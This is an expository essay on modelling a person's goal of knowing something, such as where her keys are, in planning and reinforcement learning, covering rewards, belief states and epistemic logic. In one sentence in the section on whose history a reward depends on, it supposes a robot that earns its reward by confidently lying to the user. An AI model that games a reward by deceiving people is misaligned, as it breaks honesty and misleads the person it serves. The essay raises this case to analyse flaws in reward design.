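# Modelling human tasks whose goal is knowledge, such as learning where an object is

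## The task: helping someone learn where her keys are

An epistemic goal is met when some agent knows, or truly believes, something. A traveller who asks when the last bus leaves has such a goal, and so does a woman who wants to learn where her keys are. Researchers in automated planning and reinforcement learning, two branches of artificial intelligence that deal with choosing sequences of actions, usually work with goals about the physical world, such as opening a door or getting a parcel home, and their standard tools fit those goals. But to help a person, an assistant needs a description of her task, and if the task ends with her knowing something, the standard description leaves out what she wants.

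Ana has misplaced her keys. They are in one of four closed places, and she assigns a probability of 0.4 to the desk, 0.3 to the coat, 0.2 to the shelf and 0.1 to the drawer. They are actually in the drawer. Opening a place takes her one arbitrary unit of time and effort, and looking inside shows her whether the keys are there. Her assistant is a household robot that can see the keys. It can tell Ana where they are, show her a photograph, carry the keys to her, or do nothing.

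Ana may be about to go out and want the keys in her hand, or she may be staying in and just want to know where they are, because her sister will come by to collect them. These two goals take different numbers of openings. Suppose the robot does nothing and Ana checks the four places in order, starting with the most likely. She knows where the keys are after three openings, because the desk, coat and shelf are empty and only the drawer remains. To get the keys, she has to open the drawer too.

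| What the robot does | Where the keys are once it has acted | Openings until Ana holds them | Openings until she knows where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Drawer | 4 | 3 |
| Tells her | Drawer | 1 | 0 |
| Shows her a photograph | Drawer | 1 | 0 |
| Carries them to her | Ana's hand | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows assume that Ana believes the robot and recognises the drawer in the picture.

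The keys stay in the same drawer and all four places stay shut whether the robot tells Ana where the keys are or does nothing. If Ana only wants to know where they are, she gets what she wants only when the robot tells her. Her goal is epistemic because the two outcomes differ only in what she believes. It is also *purely* epistemic because, within the task, she wants the knowledge for itself and no later physical reward depends on it. Whether this holds depends on where the modeller ends the task. If the model also included the sister's errand, and the sister relied on Ana for directions, Ana's knowledge would be a means to a physical result.

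Robots that could help Ana are now plausible. MIT News' *Could AI tell you where you left your keys?*, from June 2026, describes a robot memory that attaches detailed descriptions to the objects on a three-dimensional map, so that a language model can search the map for answers. Luca Carlone, who heads the laboratory that developed it, gives "Where did I leave my wallet?" as an example question. As the article describes it, the map holds objects and places but nothing about what the questioner believes. That may be enough for a direct question, since someone who asks where her wallet is reveals that she doesn't know, but a robot that should speak up unasked would also need information about what the person believes.

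Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, supply some of it. Their robot keeps one map of where it thinks the objects in a house are, and another of where it thinks the person believes they are. In their simulated test, a person comes home after most of her things have been moved and walks through the rooms, while the robot follows and works out what she must have seen. The robot then picks out the objects she is wrong about, and a language model selects those relevant to what she is about to do, such as cooking. With the most precise prompt they tried, 77 per cent of the selected objects were relevant, but the model found only 41 per cent of the relevant objects. The simulated person also had perfect perception, which real people lack. She learns where the pan is in order to cook, so her case resembles that of Ana on her way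 out.

It is easy to replace the goal of knowing where an object is with the goal of having it. In one worked example in *MindPower* (2025), a project on robots that reason about people's minds, David leaves a mug on the kitchen table. Mia puts it in the dishwasher while he is away, and he comes back and looks around for it. The robot's written decision includes correcting his false belief, but its list of actions consists of six physical steps that end with handing him the mug. David does learn where the mug is, because he is now holding it, and that is fine if he wanted a drink. But the same behaviour would take Ana's keys out of the drawer just before her sister came to fetch them.

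### States, rewards and sets of goals

Reinforcement learning, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, concerns an agent that interacts with an environment over a series of steps. A *state* describes the world as far as the task requires; here it records where the keys are and which places stand open. An *action* is anything an agent can do at a step. Ana's opening the coat is an action and so is the robot's speaking, although speaking leaves the keys and the four places exactly as they were. A *reward* is a number attached to taking an action in a state, written R(s, a), and each time Ana opens a place hers is −1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action, for example "open the likeliest place that is still shut". The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

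R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …

If the agent can see the whole state, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. The robot can see the whole state as far as the keys are concerned. Ana knows only what she has seen inside the places she has opened and what the robot has told or shown her, so her situation calls for a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent receives observations that may reveal only part of the state.

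In a POMDP an agent has to rely on her *history*, the sequence of her actions and observations so far. Ana might have opened the desk, seen no keys, opened the coat, and seen no keys. One can use the history to compute a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) gives the usual definition, the probability of each state given the history and the initial distribution, updated by Bayes' rule after every observation. If Ana reasons perfectly and forgets nothing, finding the desk empty removes its probability of 0.4, and dividing the other three probabilities by the remaining 0.6 gives coat 0.5, shelf 0.33 and drawer 0.17. Finding the coat empty then leaves shelf 0.67 and drawer 0.33, and finding the shelf empty raises the drawer to 1.

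The robot is certain where the keys are, but it can only guess what Ana believes from where she has looked and what she has heard. Two agents' distributions over the same drawer are easy to confuse on paper, so it helps to always say whose belief is meant.

Classical planning has neither rewards nor probabilities. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, defines a classical planning task by its states, its actions, an initial state and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. In his example, a father has to fetch his daughter's birthday present from the post office, and his plan is to go there, pick it up, go home and wrap it. Ana's wish to hold her keys fits this definition. The goal states are those in which the keys are in her hand, and "carry the keys to Ana" is a plan.

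Her other wish does not fit, because the obvious goal set, the states in which the keys are in the drawer, already contains the initial state. A plan with no steps would therefore count as a solution, even though Ana would still think the desk was the most likely place. Bolander first changes what planners search through. In his example, the present could be at either of two post offices, and he replaces the single state with the set of states that the father considers possible. The father knows a statement if it is true in every state of that set, so he knows that the present is at one of the two offices but not which one. Bolander also calls such a set a belief state, though it has no probabilities. By his test, Ana initially knows only that her keys are in one of four places.

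### Belief and knowledge

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) distinguishes knowledge from belief only by requiring that knowledge be true. It explicitly sets aside the other requirements philosophers have proposed, most notably justification. For Ana, it helps to add a condition about confidence, because if she gives the right drawer a probability of only 0.1, she hardly knows where her keys are. From here on, knowledge means a true belief held with enough confidence for the task.

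Because knowledge must be true, a change in the world can alter what an agent knows without changing her beliefs, as Klassen and his co-authors point out. Suppose Ana knows her keys are in the drawer because the robot told her, and she is almost certain of it. If a visitor moves them to the shelf while she is in another room, she no longer knows where they are, even though the probability she assigns to each location is the same as before. A robot that tracked only how certain Ana is would not detect that she had lost this knowledge.

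Conversely, if Ana had been sure from the start that the keys were in the desk, the robot could have made her belief true by putting them there without telling her. By the working definition, she would then know where they are, though few people would say she had learned it. A modeller who cares about this difference has to include it in the goal.

### Where the problem comes from

Researchers were planning for epistemic goals long before 2022. Klassen and colleagues cite a body of such work, including a 2002 paper by Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge. Ana's second wish is modelled on a narrower point, a limitation that Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith reported in their own method. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, their 2022 paper for a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety, proposed rewarding a robot partly for the return that a human could expect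 to earn after it, and tested this in a small simulated kitchen. The method does not explicitly represent the human's beliefs, which count only through the policies she might follow and the returns those policies would bring. The researchers wrote that this makes it hard to model tasks with "purely epistemic goals (e.g., to learn the location of an object)".

In the version published in 2023 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, Klassen and colleagues dropped the word "purely" and added that an explicit representation of the human's beliefs could overcome the difficulty. The earlier wording is more exact. If Ana wants the keys in her hand, knowing where they are lets her open one place instead of four, and the difference of 3 shows up in her return. If she only wants to know where they are, there is no later step in which that difference could show up. Counting the three openings her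 search would take doesn't solve this, because she would be searching only because she wants to know, and a reward function that penalizes openings and rewards nothing gives her no reason to open anything.

The authors listed explicit models of belief as future work, and two of them soon did some of that work. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith plan with statements about what agents believe and distinguish epistemic goals from "ontic" ones, which concern the physical world. In one example, an agent has to move an object from the living room to the kitchen and would prefer that the others know the object's new location, or that Bob knows it and Alice doesn't. Knowledge in this example is a preference added to a physical goal, whereas the whole task with Ana is for her to learn where her keys are.

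The 2022 and 2023 papers were mainly about a related problem, *epistemic side effects*, which are changes to someone's knowledge or beliefs that the objective did not mention. The papers introduce the idea with everyday examples. You see me pick up my car keys and conclude that I am taking the car. I eat the chocolate cake in the fridge, and you go on looking forward to it. I change your password, and you can't get into your account. A true belief can also do harm. Bob's virtual assistant correctly tells him that the mall is open, and he goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease. In a talk on the work, *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) argued that such effects may be more dangerous than a broken vase, because people can see the vase and respond, but they can't inspect someone else's beliefs. If the robot's objective mentions Ana learning where her keys are, her learning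 it is not a side effect. But if her sister has already heard that the keys are in the drawer, and the objective doesn't mention the sister's beliefs, a robot that carries the keys to Ana leaves the sister with a false belief as a side effect.

### The order of the work

The modeller first has to find out which of the two wishes Ana has. If she wants the keys in her hand, a reward or a goal set defined on world states is enough, and her beliefs matter only because they affect how quickly she gets the keys. If she wants to know where the keys are, the modeller has to specify what she should know, when, and how confidently, and whether it matters how she learns it. These decisions come before the choice of mathematics because that choice depends on them. For example, a reward for certainty is not enough if her belief also has to be correct.

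The next step is to choose how to represent the goal. One can leave Ana's beliefs implicit and look at what she can achieve afterwards, compute a reward directly from her belief, or write the goal as a formula about what she knows. In each case, the robot needs an observation model, which describes how events are assumed to affect what Ana perceives and concludes. Without one, it cannot predict whether a spoken sentence or a photograph of the inside of a drawer will improve her knowledge. The last step is to test whether Ana has learned where her keys are. This test has to involve Ana, because all earlier figures for her belief are the robot's own estimates.

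## Why a reward on world states does not capture learning

Suppose Ana only wants to know where her keys are. The world starts in state s₀, with the keys in the drawer and all four places shut. In one history, the robot tells her that the keys are in the drawer, and she hears and believes it. In the other, the robot waits and says nothing. Neither speaking nor waiting moves anything, so both histories start and end in s₀.

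A planner's goal set cannot distinguish telling Ana from doing nothing, because both end in state s₀. If the set includes s₀, the empty plan solves the task, and if it excludes s₀, telling Ana counts as a failure. A reward that depends only on the state reached has the same defect, since the reward is R(s₀) in both cases.

Many rewards also depend on the action, and the two histories differ in their actions. One contains the step (s₀, tell, s₀) and the other the step (s₀, wait, s₀), so a modeller can put a reward of 10 on telling and 0 on waiting. In a third history, the robot says the same sentence, but Ana has the kitchen tap running and doesn't hear it. In terms of world states, this step is again (s₀, tell, s₀). Any reward function R(s, a, s′) has one value for these arguments, so the robot gets the same reward whether or not Ana has learned where her keys are. If she then stays in her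 chair in both cases, the rewards at each later step are also equal, so adding them up doesn't distinguish the two histories.

Switching from an MDP to a POMDP changes what an agent can see when it chooses its actions, but not what its reward depends on. Klassen and colleagues point out that the reward functions most commonly used in both models depend on the environment's state, not on anyone's beliefs. This is only a convention, so a modeller could try to work around it.

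### Four repairs

The simplest fix is to reward the act of telling. Suppose the robot earns 10 for saying where the keys are and loses 1 for each room it has to cross. Ana is in the kitchen with the tap running, so she can't hear the robot from the next room. The robot earns 10 if it speaks from there and 9 if it goes to her first, so its best policy is to stay where it is and speak. It also earns another 10 each time it repeats the sentence, and it would earn the same for telling Ana something she already knew.

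A modeller can patch this reward by giving it only if the sentence is true, the robot is in the same room as Ana and the tap is off. The patched version is better and may be good enough in a quiet household. But the added conditions are a guess about when Ana hears the robot, so the modeller has put an implicit observation model into the reward function. The reward is wrong whenever that guess is wrong, for example when Ana is wearing earphones or doesn't trust the robot.

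The reward could instead depend on Ana's behaviour. At the start she thinks the keys are most likely in the desk, so if she walks straight to the drawer, she has probably learned something. Suppose the state includes where she is standing, and the robot earns its reward when she reaches the drawer. The robot can then earn the reward by luck, because Ana might try the drawer first on a hunch, or by asking her to fetch the scissors that lie on top. And if her sister is coming to collect the keys, Ana has no reason to get up, so the robot earns nothing for telling her where they are. This last problem is the most serious, because a reward for later behaviour can only capture learning if that behaviour depends on what Ana knows, and with a purely epistemic goal it does not have to.

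The third repair adds a memory to the state, a flag that is set when Ana sees the keys. Reinforcement learning has a general tool for this, the *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith introduced in 2018. It is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment and tracks the parts of the history that matter for the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one, so that standard learning algorithms work. In that paper's mining example, the machine records whether the agent has collected gold or platinum and later gives a reward of 1 or 1.1 accordingly.

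A flag for "Ana has seen the keys" takes only two machine states, but it doesn't track whether she knows where they are. She can know without having seen them if the robot tells her, or by elimination if she finds the desk, the coat and the shelf empty. And if she sees the keys and a visitor then moves them to the shelf, the flag stays set even though she may no longer know where they are. The table compares the three rewards on some of these cases.

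| What happens | Does Ana know where the keys are? | Reward for telling | Reward for her walk to the drawer | Reward for the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot tells her, she believes it and stays in her chair | Yes | Paid | Not paid | Not paid |
| The robot tells her while the tap is running | No | Paid | Not paid | Not paid |
| She finds desk, coat and shelf empty and stops there | Yes | Not paid | Not paid | Not paid |
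| She walks to the drawer on a hunch and hasn't opened it yet | No | Not paid | Paid | Not paid |
| She sees the keys in the drawer, and a visitor then moves them | No | Not paid | Paid | Paid |

A more detailed machine could keep a list of the places that Ana has not ruled out. With four places, there are 15 possible non-empty lists. When Ana finds the desk empty, the machine removes the desk from the list, and when she hears "in the drawer", it removes every place except the drawer. Ana knows where her keys are when one place remains and the keys are really there. This works in all five cases, provided that the machine receives as input what Ana has seen, heard and believed. But Bolander calls such a list a belief state, so the modeller is now representing what Ana considers possible.

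The list has no probabilities, and adding them makes the memory larger. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that reward machines can typically express only properties that regular languages can describe, which rules out tasks that require counting, and it proposes a more expressive kind of machine. An ordinary reward machine can easily handle fifteen lists. But if Ana gets a series of unreliable hints, each hint can move her probabilities to a new value, and in general no finite set of machine states can distinguish all these values.

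The fourth repair puts Ana's whole belief into the state. The starting state now consists of the keys in the drawer, four shut places and Ana's probabilities for those places, which are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the robot tells her where the keys are and she fully believes it, the keys and the places stay as they were, but her probabilities become 0, 0, 0 and 1. The two histories from the beginning now end in different states. A modeller can give the robot a reward of 1 when Ana's probability for the true place reaches, say, 0.95, and take it back if her probability falls below that level. This reward has the ordinary form R(s, a, s′), and it gives the right answer in every row of the table.

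But the modeller now has to say how each event changes Ana's four probabilities. The effect of a spoken sentence, for example, can depend on whether she is only half listening or whether the robot was wrong yesterday, so the modeller needs a model of her mind. The robot could see everything in the old state, but it can't see Ana's probabilities, so its MDP has become a POMDP, and it has to estimate whether it has earned its reward.

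### What the state leaves out

The fourth repair shows that a numerical reward can express Ana's goal of learning where the keys are, as long as the state includes what she believes. But the state must then contain a theory of how Ana forms beliefs, as well as a description of the keys and the four places, and most of the difficulty of the task lies in that theory. The practical question is who supplies this part of the state and how good it is.

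Ana's brain is part of the physical world, so a complete physical description would differ between the two histories. However, no household robot has such a description. Even if it had one, somebody would have to specify which arrangements of neurons amount to knowing that the keys are in the drawer, and that specification would again be a theory of her mind.

The defender's position is Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* (2004), the claim that any goal or purpose can usefully be described as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what a goal has to be like for this claim to hold. It describes a goal as a preference between histories of observations and actions, and between lotteries over such histories. Ana can therefore prefer one history to another even if both end in the same world state.

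They then ask that the preferences meet four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for rational choice. Ana must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness), and her comparisons must not run in a circle (transitivity). If she prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery at the same odds (independence). And if one lottery lies between two others in her ranking, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good to her (continuity). Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function u, which gives every history a number and every lottery the average of those numbers. From u, Bowling and colleagues construct a reward for each new step t after a history h:

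r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

For Ana, u is 1 for histories that end with her knowing where her keys are, and 0 for all others. The robot then earns 1 at the step where she learns where they are. If a visitor moves the keys, the next reward is −1, and if the robot tells her the new place, it earns 1 again. The rewards always sum to 1 if she knows at the end and 0 if she doesn't. The sum is the same whether she learned by sight, by elimination or from the robot, and the robot earns nothing for repeating what it told her.

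This result strongly supports the defender, but Bowling and colleagues note that the reward depends on the whole history. Calculating it can therefore require a complete memory, and a limited agent or observer may be unable to do so.

A second difficulty is choosing whose history the reward should depend on. The robot's history contains the position of the keys and everything the robot said, but not whether Ana heard it. Ana's history contains what she heard, but she can't tell a correct "in the drawer" from a convincing falsehood. If she pressed a button whenever she felt sure, the robot could earn its reward by lying confidently. Bowling and colleagues consider a variant in which a designer has the preferences, hands out the rewards, and may observe more than the agent does. A designer who could observe both the keys and Ana's beliefs would have a suitable history. The theorem gives such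 a designer a reward function, but it doesn't show how the designer could make those observations.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the same restriction from the agent's side. In this framework, an agent that receives only a stream of observations can have goals only about what it will observe. For a robot to have the goal that Ana knows where her keys are, its observations must include some sign that she knows, such as her answer to a question.

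### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Reinforcement learning usually uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step rather than on the whole history. Several theorems show that Markov rewards cannot express every goal, but these theorems explain the trouble with Ana's goal less well than they might seem to.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who tries to convey a task to a learning agent through rewards alone. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They prove that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey in some environments.

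In one of their examples, the agent has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts only policies that use a different action in each state. A reward on states and actions cannot make only those policies optimal. The reason is easiest to see when the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does. The value of a policy is then one amount for its action in the left state plus another for its action in the right state. The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, because each pair uses each action once in each state. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, the unacceptable ones must have it too.

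In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is, but the state records only its position. No Markov reward makes the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" better than all others. If the state also recorded the direction of the last move, a reward for repeating that direction would work.

Such cases also arise when tasks are drawn at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible. Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time if there is one and otherwise reports that there is none.

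Ana's goal resembles the grid example because in both cases the state lacks something the goal depends on. But the theorem doesn't cover her case. It concerns which rankings of policies or trajectories a reward can reproduce, given a fixed set of states. "Tell Ana" is a valid policy in s₀, and a reward of 10 for telling makes it the best one, so the task is expressible by this standard. Yet neither the reward nor any ranking of trajectories can distinguish the case where she hears the sentence from the case where she doesn't, because both are the same trajectory. The goal is lost when the modeller chooses the states, before the theorem applies.

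Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why it isn't enough for a reward to make the right policy optimal. If a task were just one desired policy that picks a fixed action in each state, some Markov reward would always express it. But in complex environments a learning algorithm rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. The reward for telling doesn't do this, because it gives the same highest value to a robot that mumbles as to one that tells Ana clearly at the first attempt.

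They study three kinds of tasks and find that Markov rewards cannot express most of them. Two of the kinds, trading off several rewards and avoiding risk, involve combining or reshaping rewards that the modeller already has, so they matter only once someone has found a reward for Ana's knowing. The third kind is *modal* tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. They give the example of an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. Philosophers and logicians also treat "Ana knows that" as a modal expression, so her goal might seem to be a modal task.

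A modal reward doesn't capture learning either. It may depend only on the state, the action and the environment's transition function, and Skalse and Abate call something possible if the transition function allows it. Ana can walk over and open the drawer whether or not the robot has told her anything, so everything the environment allows her to do in s₀ is the same in both histories. A modal reward therefore treats the two histories alike, just as an ordinary reward does. If Ana doesn't know where her keys are, she can still go to the right place, but she has no reason to pick it over the other three.

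Their theorem on modal tasks offers a useful parallel. For any single environment, a modeller can write an ordinary reward that ranks policies as the modal one does, but except in trivial cases, no single ordinary reward does so in all environments. The patched reward for telling has the same weakness. A modeller who knows the household can list the rooms, the tap and the earphones, but that list would be of little use in another household.

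Bowling and colleagues replied to the counterexamples of 2021. Their framework excludes one group of them, in which the designer cares about what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, because such policies lead to exactly the same histories. The example with two states and two actions fails for a different reason, which also applies to Ana. For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must meet a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utilities, it requires that for every step t there is a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that for any two histories A and B,

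u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

In other words, an earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it must not create a difference where there was none.

Search by elimination breaks this rule. Suppose Ana shuts each place after looking inside, so she sees inside only one place at a time. In history A, she finds the coat and the shelf empty. In history B, she finds the coat empty and then looks in the coat again. After either history alone, she doesn't know where the keys are, so u(A) and u(B) are both 0, and the right-hand side is 0 for every discount. If the step "she finds the desk empty" is added before each history, she knows after the longer A that the keys are in the drawer, but after the longer B they could still be on the shelf. The left-hand side is therefore 1. So no Markov reward on these single steps expresses her goal, even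 though a history-dependent reward does.

The remedy is the same as on the grid. Bowling and colleagues mention later work by Abel and others in which a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the example with two states. For Ana, it is enough to add the list of places she hasn't ruled out to the state. Finding the shelf empty while the desk is still on the list is then a different step from finding it empty after the desk has been ruled out.

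Since then, few people have disputed the theorem, and the debate has moved to whether its conditions suit real goals. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, advise researchers to check what they give up by writing a goal as a reward. They most criticise the completeness condition, which leaves no room for values that a person cannot compare. Ana might well be unable to say how much disturbance to her things she would accept in return for knowing where her keys are, but a reward function would still set an exchange rate between the two. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem under its stated conditions and argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the hypothesis was not designed to capture.

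Other recent work widens what a reward can depend on. *Stochastic Reward Machines* adds noisy rewards to machines that already have memory, and Abel and Ho point to a 2025 extension by Ávila Pires and others for goals such as keeping a running total within a range. These extensions help with memory, noise and the shape of the objective, but the modeller still has to supply Ana's beliefs. Abel and Ho compare such formalisms to languages with different grammars. Turkic languages, for instance, have a grammatical form that shows whether the speaker experienced something or heard about it from others. The language of world states can't express that distinction, or even that Ana has found out.

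### Knowledge depends on a set of histories

Whether Ana knows something depends on both what happened to her and what could have happened without her noticing. In epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, Ana knows a statement p if p is true in every history that she cannot tell apart from the actual one. She cannot tell two histories apart if she did and observed the same things in both.

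At the start there are four such histories for Ana, with the keys in the desk, in the coat, on the shelf or in the drawer. "The keys are in the drawer" is true in only one of them, so she doesn't know it. When she opens the desk and finds it empty, she can rule out the history with the keys in the desk. After she has checked the coat and the shelf too, only the actual history remains. The statement is now true in every history she has to consider, so she knows it without having seen the keys. The definition also explains why knowledge has to be true, since the actual history is always one of those she has to consider.

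Being told is more complicated, because what Ana learns depends on what the robot would have said if the keys were elsewhere. If the robot always names the right place, it says "in the drawer" only when the keys are there, so hearing this rules out the other three histories. A faulty robot might say "in the drawer" wherever the keys are. When the keys happen to be in the drawer, the same events occur as with the reliable robot, but Ana cannot rule out any of the four histories and learns nothing new.

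Under the working definition of knowledge as a true and confident belief, whether Ana knows where the object is depends on how much she trusts the robot. If she believes the faulty robot, she becomes sure of the right place, which counts as knowledge. If she is aware of the fault, the robot's sentence leaves her probability for the drawer at 0.1. A belief can therefore replace the set of histories only if the model of Ana includes what she assumes about the robot.

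This dependence on what else could have happened causes a further problem for defending rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic, and check for all 289 ordered pairs whether one can express everything the other can. None of the 17 has a term for what an observer knows. But they draw a relevant distinction between objectives that score each trajectory separately and average the scores, and objectives that score the whole distribution of trajectories a policy produces. The second kind can express more. For example, someone may want an outcome to have a probability of at least one half but not care how far above that it is. Averaging scores for single trajectories cannot express this.

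Ana's wish to know where her keys are can be of the same kind. Suppose she has found the coat and the shelf empty, so only the desk and the drawer remain. A truthful robot always names the right place, and a contrary robot always names the wrong one. If Ana knows which robot is speaking, she can work out where the keys are from either one's answer, so both are equally good for her purpose. But if a coin toss she can't see decides which robot speaks, and she hears "in the drawer", the keys could still be in either place, so this mixture is worse for her than either robot alone.

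Ana's preferences violate the independence condition. If she is indifferent between the two robots, she should also be indifferent between the contrary robot for certain and a coin toss between the two, but she isn't. No utility on single histories of keys and sentences can therefore reproduce her preferences, even if it takes the whole history into account. The formula for r(t; h) above needs such a utility, so it works only as long as the set of histories that Ana considers possible stays fixed while the modeller compares the robot's policies. The defender can again reply by adding to the history, in this case what Ana believes after hearing the sentence. The utility can then depend on that belief, and her preferences no longer violate the condition.

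The alternative is to state the goal for the whole set of histories. Computer scientists call such a requirement a *hyperproperty*, and *HypRL* (2025) deals with learning policies for these requirements. With either approach, the modeller can't always judge the robot's sentences one at a time. If the robot starts saying "in the drawer" whenever it is unsure, and Ana notices, she will learn less from the sentence even on days when the robot has just seen the keys there.

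## Saying exactly what the person is to know

Ana tells the robot that she can't find her keys. She might want to have them or to know where they are, so the robot or its designer must first decide which goal to serve.

### Having the keys or knowing where they are

The robot assigns probability p to Ana wanting to have the keys and 1 − p to her only wanting to know where they are. It can tell her where they are, bring them to her, or ask which she wants.

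| What the robot does | Value if she wants to have them | Value if she wants to know | Expected value | Expected value at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her | 0.7 | 1 | 1 − 0.3p | 0.79 |
| Brings them | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8p | 0.76 |
| Asks her first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The values are invented, but each has a reason. If Ana wants to have the keys, telling her where they are loses 0.3 because she still has to get up and open the drawer. If she only wants to know where they are, bringing them loses 0.8 because her sister will look in the drawer and find nothing. Asking loses 0.1 because it interrupts her, but the robot then takes the right action.

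Telling beats bringing when 1 − 0.3p is greater than 0.2 + 0.8p, which is when p is below 8/11, or about 0.73. At p = 0.7 it is slightly better to tell her, even though she probably wants the keys in her hand. A robot that first settled on her likelier wish and then served it would bring the keys and do worse, because it would ignore how much harm a wrong guess does. Asking is better than either for every p between 1/3 and 7/8. Outside that range the robot is sure enough of her wish that it does better to act without asking. A robot might also say where the keys are and offer to fetch them, which a modeller could add as a fourth row.

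Two lines of research deal with assistants that must infer what a person wants. In an *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows, and the robot learns about it from her behaviour. In *inverse planning*, an observer assumes that a person acts more or less sensibly towards some goal, works out how probable her actions would be under each candidate goal, and applies Bayes' rule. Either method could supply p, but in their usual form both define the candidates in terms of the physical world. The hidden reward depends on the world state and the actions, and the candidate goals are typically places to reach or objects to get, so the modeller would have to add Ana's wish to know as a candidate.

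Even then, watching her search helps little. If she tries the most likely places first, she searches the desk, the coat and the shelf under either wish, so these three actions are equally probable under both and p stays at 0.7. Her behaviour differs only at the next step, when she either opens the drawer or sits down again, and by then she knows where the keys are. A robot that considered only physical goals would probably take her sitting down as a sign that she had given up, and might bring her the keys. The robot can avoid both the delay and the mistake by asking her at the start which she wants.

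### That, whether and where

Suppose Ana answers that she only wants to know where her keys are. The modeller now needs a way to write this down. Logicians write Kφ for "the agent knows φ", which again means that φ is true in every state the agent considers possible. Thielscher, in *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot*, uses the same definition for robots. Below, K without a subscript stands for Ana's knowledge, and in(x) means that the keys are in place x. The signs ¬, ∨ and ∃x mean "not", "or" and "there is an x such that". Three goals are easy to mix up:

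- K in(drawer): Ana knows that the keys are in the drawer.
- K in(drawer) ∨ K ¬in(drawer): Ana knows whether the keys are in the drawer.
- ∃x K in(x): there is a place where Ana knows the keys to be, or in ordinary words, she knows where they are.

As long as the keys are in the drawer, the three goals are equivalent, because Ana can't know something false, such as that the keys are in the desk or that they are not in the drawer. The goals differ once the keys could be somewhere else, which matters if the robot has to look for them itself or if the modeller wants to reuse the goal tomorrow.

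| Where the keys are and what Ana has learned | Knows that they are in the drawer | Knows whether they are in the drawer | Knows where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the drawer, and she has learned nothing yet | No | No | No |
| In the drawer, and the robot has told her so | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On the shelf, and she has found the drawer empty | No | Yes | No |
| On the shelf, and the robot has told her so | No | Yes | Yes |

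Only the last column matches Ana's wish in every row. Knowing *whether* the keys are in the drawer is too weak a goal, since Ana achieves it even if she learns that the drawer is empty. Knowing *that* they are in the drawer is a worse goal, because if the keys are on the shelf, the robot can achieve it only by putting them in the drawer and telling her they are there.

The order of K and ∃x also matters. "Ana knows that the keys are somewhere" and "there is a place where Ana knows the keys to be" look alike in symbols:

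K ∃x in(x)

∃x K in(x)

For the four places, they come to

K (in(desk) ∨ in(coat) ∨ in(shelf) ∨ in(drawer))

K in(desk) ∨ K in(coat) ∨ K in(shelf) ∨ K in(drawer)

At the start, Ana considers four states possible, and in each the keys are in one of the four places. The upper formula is therefore already true. The lower one is false, because no single place holds the keys in all four states. If a modeller wrote the upper formula as the goal, doing nothing would achieve it.

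The same distinction matters for Thielscher's robot. It may be certain that Room 411 has an open door, because every state it considers possible has at least one door open, without knowing which door that is. His rule for entering a room requires the robot to know that a particular door is open, since it has to choose one to go through. Stone (1998), in *Abductive Planning with Sensing*, discusses a well-known puzzle in which one of two packages is a bomb and an agent can defuse it by dunking it in water. If the agent doesn't know which package is the bomb, it can't choose to carry out the plan "dunk whichever package is the bomb", so it has to dunk both. If it does know, one dunking is enough. In both examples, the missing knowledge affects what the agent can do next. Ana has nothing to do next, so the modeller has to express the distinction in the formula itself.

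Stone's agent can also know in advance that using a bomb detector will enable it to pick the right package, even though it doesn't yet know which package that is. Similarly, Ana's robot can plan to look for the keys and then tell her where they are, before it knows where they are itself. To make such plans, a planner needs rules for how each action updates what an agent knows.

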